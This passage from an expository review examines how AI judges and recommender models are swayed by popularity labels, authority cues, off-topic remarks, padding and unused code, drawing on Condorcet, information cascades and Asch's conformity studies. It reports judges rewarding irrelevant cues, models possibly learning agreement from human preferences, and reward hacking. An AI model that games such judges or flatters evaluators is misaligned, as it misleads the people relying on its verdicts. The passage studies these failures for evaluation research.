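Popularity claims had a much larger effect when AI models had to choose a product or a research paper. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a request and five options, one slightly better than the rest. In the shopping task, the best product met every requirement and each of the others missed exactly one. In the paper review task, the best option was an accepted paper with an average reviewer rating above 7, and the others had ratings between 5 and 6. Each task had 200 requests.

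The researchers then added a popularity label to one of the weaker options. Products got labels such as "#1 Best Seller", "Amazon's Choice" or "Viral on TikTok". Papers got a sentence claiming, for example, that the code had over 12,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, or that a discussion of the paper had received five million views. The table shows how often the models chose the best option, in percent, before and after the label:

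| Model | Shopping | Paper review |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5 → 62.5 | 92.5 → 67.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0 → 55.5 | 90.0 → 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.0 → 66.5 | 94.0 → 86.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5 → 71.0 | 85.0 → 69.0 |

Tang and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by 18.5 to 24.5 points in shopping and 8 to 25.5 in paper review. The 24.5 for Gemini 3 Pro seems to be an error, since the two accuracies printed for it differ by 28.5. This model's results are also the least certain. Its accuracy on unaltered shopping requests ranged from 72% to 94% in different parts of the study, which suggests that either the requests or the model's choices varied a lot.

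The study reports no consistency rate, but chance is unlikely to explain drops this large in all four models. The extra text alone is also unlikely to explain them, because accuracy in shopping fell by at most 6.5 points when the researchers lengthened a weaker product's description without adding a label.

In a published example, DeepSeek-R1 has to find a stainless steel deep frying pan for a customer. It first chooses a pan with three bonded layers of metal that heats evenly. After another pan gets "Best Seller" and "Amazon's Choice" labels, the model chooses that one and mentions the labels in its reasoning. Some of these choices are close, however. The second pan's name describes it as a deep frying pan, as the customer requested, so it was arguably the better choice all along.

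The studies differ in too many ways to say for certain why the labels were so much more effective than the claim that 93% of people agree with a solution, but several reasons are plausible. The options in the recommendation study were close in quality, and the models had no calculation to check. A label like "Best Seller" also looks as if it came from the store rather than the seller. Sales are also a common sign of quality, unlike the number of people who agree with a proof.

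### What a popularity claim is worth in money

Counting how often a model chooses the popular option has a limitation. Two claims that both win nearly every time look equally strong, even if one of them would still win against a much better rival. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, solve this by making the product with the claim more expensive. They show a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, add a sentence to one of them, and raise its price until the model chooses it only half the time. They call the extra cost the price-equivalent:

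- PE = the smallest premium g for which S(g) ≤ 0.5

Here S(g) is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product with the claim when that product costs g percent more than the other. Suppose two pairs of headphones are identical, but one is described as a best-seller and the other costs $100. If the model chooses the best-seller in 70% of trials when it costs $112 and in 30% when it costs $118, a straight line between these points crosses 50% at $115, so the claim is worth 15% of the price. Each product is shown first equally often and carries the claim equally often, so neither the order nor the product itself can explain the result.

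The popularity claims came in four strengths:

| Strength | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Weak | "A popular choice." |
| Moderate | "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." |
| Strong | "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." |
| Very strong | "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." |

Other sentences mentioned experts or said that only a few items were left. At equal prices, six of the tested cues won at least 95% of the time, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A 1.6% price difference would hardly matter to a buyer, but a cue worth 21.4% could lead the model to recommend a $120 product over the same product for $100.

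When the products are otherwise the same, choosing the best-seller harms the buyer only if the model accepts a higher price for it. Even then, Buecheler and colleagues don't call the whole price-equivalent a bias, because sales figures can carry real information about a product.

They also tested the typed decision model Jev, which resisted most of the cues but not the strongest popularity claims. This fits the results for notes, where a claimed majority of 90% swayed Jev more than one of 60%. Jev may also react to opinions more generally. In an experiment cited by Lukassen and colleagues, adding one observer's opinion to the input changed 12.1% of Jev's decisions, while adding two unrelated sentences changed 4.6%.

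Jev is the only model from the second half of 2026 in these studies. Nobody seems to have repeated the mathematics test with current LLM judges such as GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5, so it is unclear whether they penalize popularity claims as GPT-4o did.

### Many people or one expert

A sentence such as "nearly all astronomers agree" appeals to both popularity and expertise, so it can't show which one a judge reacts to. *BAIT* treats the two appeals as separate triggers and warns that they can occur in the same passage.

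Benchmarks often put claims of majority support and invented references in different places, which makes the results hard to compare. Zhou and colleagues put the claimed majority in a note and the invented reference inside the answer. If judges reacted more strongly to one of them, the reason could be its content or its location.

Hwang and colleagues tested claims of majority support and claims that an expert had checked the solution, placing them inside the answers, and the expert claims were more persuasive. Across the four main judges, the expert claim raised scores in 18 of 24 cases and the majority claim in 11. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the expert claim raised scores by 3.3% to 6.2% across the six benchmarks, while the majority claim never raised them by more than 2.0%.

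But the order depends on the task. In the recommendation study by Tang and colleagues, authority cues lowered all four models' accuracy more than popularity labels did when the models chose papers, but less when they chose products. For Gemini 3 Pro, an impressive affiliation or award lowered accuracy in paper review by 38 points, and a popularity label lowered it by 12. This pattern seems sensible as a rough reflection of how well each kind of cue usually indicates quality, though the authority cue for products was a famous brand name, which is not quite the same as an expert's approval.

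### Famous options and common arguments

A model may also prefer a famous option even when nobody claims it is popular. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions. They measured each option's fame by its Wikipedia page views, then changed the wrong options while keeping the question and the correct answer the same. In one example, the correct answer is Marie de' Medici, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite chooses the more famous Marguerite of Valois.

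The paper's most striking figure is a correlation of −0.89 between how famous the chosen option is and whether it is correct. But this comes from a version of the test in which every wrong option is more famous than the correct one. Choosing a more famous option is then always a mistake, so a strong negative correlation is largely built in. It is more informative to compare accuracy, in percent, between versions:

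| Model | Random wrong options | Wrong options all more famous | Wrong options all less famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2 | 31.1 | 30.9 |

Claude and Gemini did about 9 points worse when the wrong options were more famous, which suggests that fame makes these models more likely to pick a wrong option. The three smaller models showed almost no difference, even though the paper describes the bias as weaker in the leading models. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some very famous wrong options are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question, which could hide the effect.

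Fame and popularity claims therefore need different tests. A researcher can test a popularity claim by deleting the sentence "most people choose this option", but testing the effect of Marguerite of Valois's fame requires replacing the option. To see which has more influence, the researcher could add the popularity claim to the less famous option and check whether the model switches to it.

Widely used arguments may have a similar advantage. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays built on common arguments with essays built on rare ones, and all six automatic evaluators favored the common arguments. The preference was clearest in evaluators that predict what people will like and weaker in those that assess argument or writing quality. An essay can benefit from this preference without mentioning that its arguments are popular, so a judge that ignores every popularity claim could still favor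 what most people think.

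## When popularity is evidence and when it is not

Anyone who calls a judge biased for following a popularity claim assumes that the claim should not have affected the verdict. The argument for this is short:

1. A verdict should depend only on how good the answers are.
2. What people believe or prefer does not make an answer good.
3. So a claim about what people believe or prefer should not change the verdict.

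Logic textbooks call the opposite view the appeal to popularity, or *argumentum ad populum*, and usually list it as a fallacy. Lander University's *Ad Populum*, a page for logic students, describes the appeal as sometimes persuasive but normally fallacious without direct evidence for the conclusion. The question about winter fits this description, since the Earth's tilt would still cause the seasons if everyone believed the distance explanation.

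The second step is true of most questions, but the conclusion follows only if nothing except what makes an answer good can help a judge identify a good answer. That premise is false. Hahn and Hornikx (2016), in *A normative framework for argument quality*, give the example of a street full of people with digital cameras. The cameras don't make London a tourist destination, but they are a reason to think that it is one. In the same way, popularity may be a sign that an answer is correct. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, argued that the traditional fallacies can be weak or strong arguments, depending on their content. An appeal to popularity is strong when the people are likely to be right and have formed their opinions independently.

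### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting a majority in 1785. His theorem has three conditions:

- The voters choose between two options, exactly one of which is correct.
- Each voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, and p is greater than 0.5.
- The votes are independent, so knowing that one voter is right doesn't make it any more or less likely that another is.

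Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is correct increases with the size of the group and approaches 1. (The number of voters should be odd, to avoid ties.) With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time. With 11 voters the figure is 75%, and with 101 it is 98%.

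None of these voters knows much, but their independent errors tend to cancel out. By the same theorem, if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 2% of the time.

Independent voting does not easily explain the large majorities in the popularity notes. If people are right 60% of the time and vote independently, about 60% of them will choose the correct answer, and a 90% majority will almost never occur. A real 90% majority suggests either that the question is easy or that people's opinions are not independent. A good judge hardly needs help with an easy question, and opinions that aren't independent are much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

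### Copying and shared mistakes

Independence is the condition that real crowds are most likely to violate. The table shows how often the majority of 101 people is right if each person alone would be right 60% of the time on average:

| How people reach their opinions | Majority correct |
|---|---|
| Independently | 98% |
| A quarter of the questions mislead everyone | 75% |
| Each person has a 20% chance of copying one opinion leader | 72% |
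| One after another, seeing all earlier choices | 63% |

People can make the same mistake without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot prevents voters from influencing each other, but shared evidence or shared ways of thinking can still influence them all. In the second row, people are right 70% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 30% on the rest, which still averages 60%. The majority is almost always right on the first group of questions and almost always wrong on the second. Asking ten million people instead of 101 would not help. The question about winter could easily belong to the second group, because everyone knows that moving away from a fire makes you colder.

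The opinion leader comes from an example in Hahn and Hornikx. Each follower is right 68% of the time when the leader is right, but only 48% of the time when the leader is wrong. In a very large group, the majority is almost certainly right when the leader is and wrong when the leader is, so the group is right about as often as its leader, 60% of the time. A group of 101 does a little better because its majority is sometimes right by chance when the leader is wrong.

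The last row describes an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore what they know themselves and follow the people before them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, explain it with people who each get a private hint about which of two options is better. They see what others chose before them, but not the hints behind those choices:

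1. Ann has nobody to follow, so she goes with her hint and chooses A.
2. Bob can infer Ann's hint from her choice. If his own hint favors A, he chooses A. If it favors B, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he also chooses A.
3. Carol's hint favors B. It cancels out Ann's, but Bob's choice is still some evidence for A, since he probably had a hint for A too. She therefore chooses A, and would have done so whatever her own hint was.
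4. Dan knows that Carol would have chosen A in any case, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was and also chooses A, as does everyone after him.

Even though nobody in the example is foolish or dishonest, a thousand people may end up choosing A when only the first two choices contained any information. If each hint is right 60% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula gives a 63% chance that the crowd settles on the better option, barely more than Ann's 60% chance alone.

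The effect may be common wherever people can see what is already popular. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite an experiment with several separate online music markets, where people could see what earlier visitors had downloaded. The songs' popularity rankings correlated only very weakly between markets. Shoppers and GitHub users also see earlier choices, so a best-seller label or a high star count can overstate how many people made up their own minds.

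### How far a note should move a judge

Bayes' rule gives the exact change in a judge's belief that a piece of evidence justifies. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

- New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose a judge has read two answers and gives Answer B a 0.30 probability of being better. It then reads a note that most people prefer B. If such a note is three times as likely when B is better as when A is better, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the odds rise from 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43 to 3 × 0.43 = 1.29. That is a probability of 1.29 / 2.29 = 0.56, so the judge should now choose B.

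| Probability before the note | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the note | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 | 0.56 | Yes |
| 0.30 | 1 (note attached at random) | 0.30 | No |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.14 | No |

The same note can therefore justify changing the verdict on a close pair but not on a clear one. A ratio above 2.3 is enough when the starting probability is 0.30, but the ratio has to exceed 19 when the starting probability is 0.05.

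The ratio depends on how people formed their opinions. The opinion of one person who is right 60% of the time has a ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The majority opinion of 101 such people, each judging independently, has a ratio of almost 50, enough to overturn even a confident verdict. A crowd in a cascade has a ratio of about 1.7, however large it is.

The experiments used invented percentages, so the notes contained no real evidence. When a note names each answer in turn, as in CoBBLEr, the true ratio is 1. In the study by Lukassen and colleagues, popularity notes always named the worse answer, so a judge given the design should have rejected the answer they named. But a judge sees only one prompt and has to estimate how trustworthy the note is. If it assigns a one-in-five chance that such a note reports a real survey with a ratio of 3, and otherwise treats the note as naming an answer at random,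 the overall ratio is about 1.2. The probability then rises only from 0.30 to 0.34. A sensible judge with no information about the source may therefore shift slightly towards the named answer, but not much.

Judges must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If people preferred Answer B because it is clearly written, and the judge has already given B credit for clarity, the note about B's popularity adds less than it seems to. The judge should weigh the note by the ratio that remains after it has accounted for everything it can see for itself.

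### Hard cases

There may be no correct answer to which of two poems is more beautiful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that judgments of taste may only express desires, in which case Condorcet's theorem does not apply, because the crowd has nothing to be right about. But a developer may want the judge to predict which poem most readers will enjoy. Readers' actual preferences are then excellent evidence. The second step of the argument against popularity also fails, because a good answer for this purpose is one that readers like.

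A true statement about popular belief can answer a question like "What do most people think causes winter?" The judge should still check whether the statement is true, because an invented percentage is not evidence of public opinion.

Mathematical proofs are at the other extreme. A judge that has checked every step of a proof learns nothing from being told that 93% of people agree with it. But a judge that can't follow the proof may reasonably rely on mathematicians who checked it independently. How much popularity should count therefore depends on the judge's ability as well as on the crowd. The wrong solutions in the study by Hwang and colleagues contained errors that a capable judge could find, so there was little excuse for raising their scores because of a claimed majority.

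Popularity claims by an interested party are usually weak evidence, because a seller has the same reason to call a product popular whether it is good or bad. Such a claim can even be evidence that an answer is bad. If 90% of bad answers and 60% of good ones include a popularity claim, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67, and a 0.30 probability that an answer is good should fall to 0.22 when it includes one. The lower scores GPT-4o gave to answers containing self-praise may therefore be reasonable. Reward hacking can also make such claims useless as evidence, because the ratio approaches 1 as they become equally common in good and bad answers.

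An instruction from the judge's operator, the person or company that uses the judge, can change the task, but it is not evidence about the answers. A judge told to "choose the answer that won our customer survey" makes no mistake about quality by obeying. The notes in the experiments are a less clear case. They contain no instruction, but they appear in the operator's prompt, so a judge could take them as a hint about which verdict the operator wants. That possibility no longer excuses following the notes if the operator explicitly tells the judge to ignore other people's opinions.

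### Why people follow a majority

Psychologists have had the same problem interpreting experiments on people. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes early experiments in which students gave their opinion twice, the second time after hearing what a large group or an expert supposedly thought. The group's opinion was often made up, as in the notes for AI judges. Many students moved toward it, but Asch suspected that some were only giving the answer they thought the experimenter wanted.

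Asch's own experiment used a question with an obvious answer. Groups of young men had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth, a task people get wrong less than 1% of the time when they are alone. All but one man in each group worked for the experimenter, and these men unanimously gave a wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. In those rounds, the 123 real participants followed the majority 36.8% of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

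A majority of three was almost as effective as any larger one:

| People giving the wrong answer | Participants' errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 31.8% |
| 7 | 37.1% |
| 15 | 31.2% |

If these opinions were independent, each additional one would be further evidence. But the participants answered aloud, one after another, so later speakers could have been copying earlier ones. Some participants suspected that the others were "sheep" following the first speaker but still went along. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed a similar gap between what it wrote about popularity and how it judged.

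Following Asch's majority was more reasonable than it looks. If everyone judges independently and is right 99% of the time, then when three people disagree with one, the odds are nearly 10,000 to 1 that the three are right. The participants' mistake was to assume that the others were giving their honest opinions, which only a few doubted.

Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, distinguished two reasons people agree with others. Informational influence means accepting what others say as evidence about reality. Normative influence means conforming to what others expect, for example to avoid ridicule, so people may say things they don't believe.

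Deutsch and Gerard varied the social pressure in Asch's experiment to test whether people conform to fit in with the group or because they treat its answers as information. Participants who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.1 errors in the direction of the majority. When partitions separated them and they answered by pressing buttons, the average fell to 5.9. It rose to 12.5 when they still used buttons but believed that their group could win theater tickets for making few errors. Although the prize rewarded accuracy, about half of these participants mentioned feeling an obligation to the group. Even with buttons and no prize, participants made more errors than people do alone, which suggests that they also treated the others' answers as information.

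*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated the line test in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33%. Paying participants for correct answers lowered it only to 25%. The study also found 38% conformity on political opinions, where there may be no correct answer to infer from the majority.

An AI judge reading a note has no group in front of it and can't be embarrassed, so informational influence seems the closer comparison. Deutsch and Gerard point out that a person might revise a judgment after reading a measuring instrument, with no social pressure involved. But normative influence may also have a counterpart in AI judges. Developers train many language models on human preferences, and if people reward agreement, a model may learn to agree whether or not agreement is evidence of anything. A researcher can't tell from the verdict alone which kind of influence produced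 it.

### A rational judge can still be biased

A judge that changes its verdict because of a popularity claim is biased by the working definition, but the change may still be rational. For example, the judge may move its estimate from 0.30 to 0.56 because it has good reason to trust the claim. A single changed verdict is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning, especially when the two answers are close in quality.

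Patterns across many verdicts are more revealing. Vicuna followed notes that claimed 0% support, and notes swayed the typed decision models even when they judged which answer was more detailed. No sensible reading of the notes justifies either result. A judge that gives up near-certain verdicts as easily as close ones would also be hard to defend, because it would have to treat an anonymous sentence as extremely strong evidence. A cleaner test would tell the judge that a coin toss decided which answer the note names. The note's likelihood ratio would then be 1, so any remaining effect would be an error.

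Developers still have a good reason to want judges that ignore even honest popularity claims. A judge that follows the crowd is like Carol, whose choice was rational but gave Dan no new information. If the judge follows a user survey and a developer then treats its verdict as a second opinion alongside that survey, the developer counts the survey twice. Hahn and Hornikx note that a person who knows less than average can still make a group more accurate by being independent enough of the others, and the same should hold for an AI judge.

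Some courts protect independence in a similar way. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that, according to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority. A senior judge's opinion was surely good evidence, but junior judges who heard it first might have stopped contributing their own.

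## Off-topic remarks and padded answers

Popularity can at least be weak evidence that an answer is good. What the writer of an answer likes to eat is no evidence at all, so a judge that reacts to it doesn't have the same excuse. But irrelevant material comes in several forms, and a result for one form may not hold for another:

| Form | Example for the question about winter | Place |
|---|---|---|
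| Off-topic note | "The writer of Answer B likes to eat oranges." | In the prompt, beside the answers |
| Off-topic text | "The rings of Saturn consist mostly of water ice." | Inside the answer |
| Needless length | "In other words, we get less heat because the Sun is farther away." | Inside the answer |

A test of whether a judge rewards interesting padding needs off-topic text inside the answer. A note about oranges is not part of the answer, so a judge has no reason to credit the answer for it, and the note isn't very interesting. Needless length doesn't test this either, because the extra text stays on topic. A judge that rewards it may be mistaking length for thoroughness, which is a different error from rewarding an interesting digression.

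Researchers don't always distinguish these forms. Ye and colleagues conclude that judges are sensitive to irrelevant content in responses, but they added their remark about pasta as a note in the prompt and left the responses unchanged.

### Notes about oranges

CoBBLEr's off-topic notes say, for example, that System Star likes to eat oranges and apples. Koo and colleagues scored them in the same way as the popularity notes, by the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the named answer both times. A judge choosing at random would score about 25:

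| Judge | Popularity note (85%) | Off-topic note |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 72 | 82 |
| Alpaca | 75 | 81 |
| Vicuna | 81 | 78 |
| InstructGPT | 85 | 54 |
| Human raters | 47 | 35 |
| Baize | 82 | 24 |
| Cohere | 82 | 14 |
| ChatGPT | 86 | 6 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 |

The three models most affected by the remarks are mid-sized, with 12 or 13 billion parameters. They followed a remark about fruit roughly as often as a claim about what most people prefer. Vicuna and Alpaca also followed notes claiming 0% support, so these models probably favored any answer that the prompt singled out, whatever the reason. By contrast, ChatGPT and the Cohere model followed the popularity note in more than 80% of pairs but rarely the off-topic one, so the claimed majority itself must have influenced them.

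Eight of the 16 judges scored above 25. The human raters scored 35, though some of that may come from careless clicking rather than the remark about oranges.

### Judges that avoid the named answer

CoBBLEr counts only how often a judge chooses the answer named in the remark, so ChatGPT's score of 6 does not show that it was nearly immune. CALM counts every changed verdict, and its remark about pasta had a clear effect on ChatGPT. With a robustness rate of 0.71 and a consistency rate of 0.91, ChatGPT changed 19 more verdicts per 100 with the remark than without it. ChatGPT may have become less likely to choose the answer that the remark was about, which would explain both results, although the two benchmarks use different prompts and answers.

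For the other five judges in CALM, the excess ranged from 4 in 100 for Claude-3.5 to about 14 for GPT-4o. These figures are more reliable than CALM's for popularity notes, because both rates cover all 439 pairs. Claude-3.5 reacted least to the off-topic remark and most to the claimed majority. When Ye and colleagues asked Claude-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo to look for possible sources of bias in such prompts, both found the off-topic remark every time.

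On average, the remark changed more verdicts when it was about the better answer. Ye and colleagues suggest that irrelevant information disrupts the evaluation of strong answers more than that of weak ones. The same pattern would appear if judges tended to avoid whichever answer the remark was about, because a judge that usually prefers the better answer has more verdicts that could change when the remark is about that answer.

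The results of Wang and colleagues support avoidance, because they report accuracy separately for each placement. Their note said that one of the answers "will go hiking this weekend". The table shows accuracy in percent on the 100 pairs from Emerton-DPO, where the effect was largest:

| Judge | No note | Note on the correct answer | Note on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 | 40 | 90 |
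| GPT-4o | 80 | 56 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 | 80 | 60 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 56 | 82 |
| R1-70b | 78 | 74 | 71 |
| Average | 75 | 57 | 84 |

Accuracy rose when the hiking note was about the wrong answer, so the judges must have moved away from whichever answer it was about. If the note had only confused them, accuracy should have fallen in both columns. The accuracy gap between the two placements averages 27 points. On the other three sets of preference data it is smaller, 8 to 14 points, but always in the same direction.

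Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models resist distraction better, and their table supports this here. The gap was 26 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 50 for DeepSeek-V3. R1-70b had almost no gap, compared with 27 points for Llama 3.3. The paper's best-known figure, an 18% loss for R1 on this set, is relative to R1's starting accuracy, which fell 12 percentage points, from 68% to 56%. It can't be compared directly with the paper's 4% loss on factual questions, which is in percentage points.

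On the factual multiple-choice questions, average accuracy never moved by more than 3 points, but many individual answers changed. GPT-4o kept only 42% of its chemistry answers when the hiking remark was about the correct option, and 37% when it was about a wrong one. It had changed its answers about as often after the popularity note, so most of these changes probably happened by chance.

Nobody knows why judges avoid the named answer. One possibility is that a silly remark makes the answer look like part of a faulty prompt. Wang and colleagues print some of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about where a pear was at the beginning of a story. The reasoning describes "Answer A will go hiking this weekend" as unrelated to the question, raises the possibility of a typing error, and includes an attempt to work out how the prompt fits together. But the example doesn't fit the general pattern, because R1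 ends up choosing Answer A, the one named in the remark. Wang and colleagues count this as a mistake, although both answers correctly say that the pear was in the red suitcase.

Irrelevant words can also sway a judge without mentioning either answer. When Wang and colleagues put "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, the DeepSeek models chose the second answer more often. "Wait" often comes before a correction in such models' written reasoning, so they may have treated the first answer as a rejected draft and the second as the conclusion. If so, the phrase worked because it seemed meaningful, unlike the remark about hiking.

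### Off-topic notes in 2026

Off-topic notes now seem to have little effect. Lukassen and colleagues tested CALM's remark on 439 pairs of answers, attaching it to each answer in turn, and none of the eight typed decision models met their criterion for a bias. Popularity notes, which were also placed beside the answers in the prompt, did bias five of these models. So those five don't follow just any sentence about an answer, as Vicuna seemed to.

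The control note about a software engineer is also an irrelevant remark about the supposed writer, and it had little effect on either the typed decision models or the LLM judges of 2026. This was so even though the note is slightly more relevant than a remark about pasta, since a profession could hint at competence on a programming question.

### Distracted evaluation

Tests of extra material inside the answers use a confusing variety of names. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, introduced the term "distracted evaluation" for a judge that reacts to something other than the criterion in its instructions. For a question x and a criterion p, let y be an answer and y_f the same answer with a distracting feature f. If R is the judge's evaluation, distracted evaluation means:

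- R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p), although p(y) = p(y_f)

The definition applies when the evaluation changes even though the two versions are equally good by the stated criterion. It would cover adding an off-topic sentence, such as one about Saturn, but the researchers tested a confident tone, flattery and wordiness. Only wordiness comes close to padding, and it also includes a more complex vocabulary.

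The main question was whether comparing two answers makes this problem worse than scoring each answer separately. Tripathi and colleagues started with pairs from MT-bench and recorded which answer each judge preferred. OpenAI's model o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer with one of the three features, and the judge evaluated the pair again. The table shows how often wordiness reversed the preference, in percent:

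| Judge | Comparing two answers | Scoring each answer from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 35.5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 35.2 | 8.0 |

The results for a confident tone and flattery were almost the same. Across all three features, comparisons changed in about 35% of cases and scores in about 9%. Larger judges did no better than smaller ones.

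The 35% probably includes some justified changes. The answers in MT-bench date from 2023, and o3-mini, a much newer model, may have improved them while making them wordier. A neutral rewrite by o3-mini would have shown how much of the effect comes from rewriting alone. This problem affects both formats, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.

The coarse scale is a better explanation. In a second experiment, the judges evaluated pairs of answers that a program had confirmed followed the same formatting instructions equally well. Judges scoring the answers separately gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, while judges comparing them directly declared a tie in only 2% to 7%. A tie was correct here, so separate scoring did better. But a seven-point scale also hides small differences that matter. For example, a judge that gave every answer a 6 would never reverse a preference,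 but it would be useless for ranking.

The second experiment has a cleaner criterion than the first because the judges had to consider only whether an answer met its formatting requirements, such as having exactly three paragraphs, and a wordier style can't help with that. When comparing two answers, the judges still favored the altered versions. A confident tone worked best on the larger models, while the smaller ones often favored wordiness.

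### Anecdotes inside customer service answers

Adding off-topic text to ordinary answers is the most direct test of whether interesting padding sways judges. Gao and colleagues included such text in their study of AI judges for communication systems, defining it as unrelated anecdotes, flowery descriptions and off-topic facts. Six judges scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 10. Three were general models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5), and three were small models trained as judges.

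As with the popularity claims, the altered answers generally scored lower than the originals, so the study gives no evidence that anecdotes tend to raise these judges' scores. The lower scores may have been justified, since the instructions stressed relevance as well as correctness.

The original scores were so high that the changes had little room to raise them. Clumsy writing in the altered answers could also account for part of a lower score. The researchers meant to keep only altered answers that GPT-4o scored at least 9, but in the main test, GPT-4o gave those with false or irrelevant references an average of only 3.9. The main test may have used a stricter prompt, or the filter may not have worked as intended. Either way, not all the altered answers were as polished as the design required.

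Padding lowered scores much less. GPT-4o's average score fell from 9.12 for the original answers to 8.78 for the wordy versions, so it already penalized needless length slightly.

### Code that does nothing

Computer programs offer a cleaner test, because they can contain text that doesn't affect what they do. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected solutions that people had submitted to programming contests. For each of five programming languages, they chose 200 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. LLM judges had to decide whether a solution was correct, without running it.

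The researchers then inserted an unused function at the beginning of the program. They took it from a correct solution to another problem, so the code was sensible but irrelevant. Unused functions are untidy, but the judges had to assess only correctness. Any systematic change in their verdicts, for or against the program, was therefore a mistake.

A single unused function had no consistent effect. On Python programs, it lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 85% to 78% for correct programs and from 37% to 33% for incorrect ones. It raised the acceptance rate of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 80% to 82% for correct programs and from 37% to 43% for incorrect ones.

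Moon and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash programs with up to eight unused functions:

| Unused functions | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

With eight added functions, the programs were five to six times as long as the originals, and the judge accepted more than half of the incorrect ones. Its accuracy on correct programs rose by almost 10 points, so a test with only those programs would have made the padding look helpful. Across correct and incorrect programs together, accuracy fell from about 72% to 68%.

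The researchers concede that they can't separate the effect of the extra functions from that of the extra length. In another experiment, they replaced variable names with random letters, which makes a program harder to read without adding instructions. With 24-letter names, Gemini accepted 84% of correct Python programs and 48% of incorrect ones, similar to the result for four unused functions. Single-letter names made the judge stricter, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. All these names were meaningless, so obscurity alone can't explain the difference. Length probably matters in itself, at least for this judge.

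All these judges date from 2025 or earlier. Current models may react differently, especially since many can run a program to see whether it works.

### From rewarding padding to punishing it

In CALM's test of needless length, another model expanded the worse of two correct answers to a mathematics or science question. The excess of changed verdicts ranged from 2 per 100 for GPT-4o to 11 per 100 for Qwen2. Judges usually pick the better answer in these pairs, so most of the changed verdicts probably switched to the padded answer. Some 2024 judges therefore seem to have rewarded padding a little. Ye and colleagues also varied the length and found that some judges tended to pick longer answers, while others tended to reject very long ones.

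*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, an audit from July 2026, added the same harmless string of text to answers from LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges. Adding a fixed string is simpler than rewriting an answer and avoids accidental changes. The rate of verbosity bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest judge, and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. However, the paper neither quotes the string nor explains how it calculates the rate. The 0.547 could be the share of verdicts that changed or the share that went to the padded answer, and in the second case a judge choosing at random would score 0.5. The rates are therefore informative only as a comparison between judges. Qwen3-1.7B was also a poor judge without the padding, with an accuracy of only 46% on the original pairs.

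Lukassen and colleagues padded each answer in turn, using CALM's pairs and its instructions for the rewriting model. All five LLM judges of 2026 were biased against the better answer when it was padded, as were three of the eight typed decision models. GPT-3.5 Turbo instead favored padded answers. As with the emotional rewrites, a test that changed only the worse answer would have missed most of the new effect.

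Length and elaborate writing may also affect judges separately. Lukassen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Jev did not prefer the longer of two answers, but its accuracy dropped by 8.8 points when the worse answer was written more elaborately.

### Whether punishing padding is a mistake

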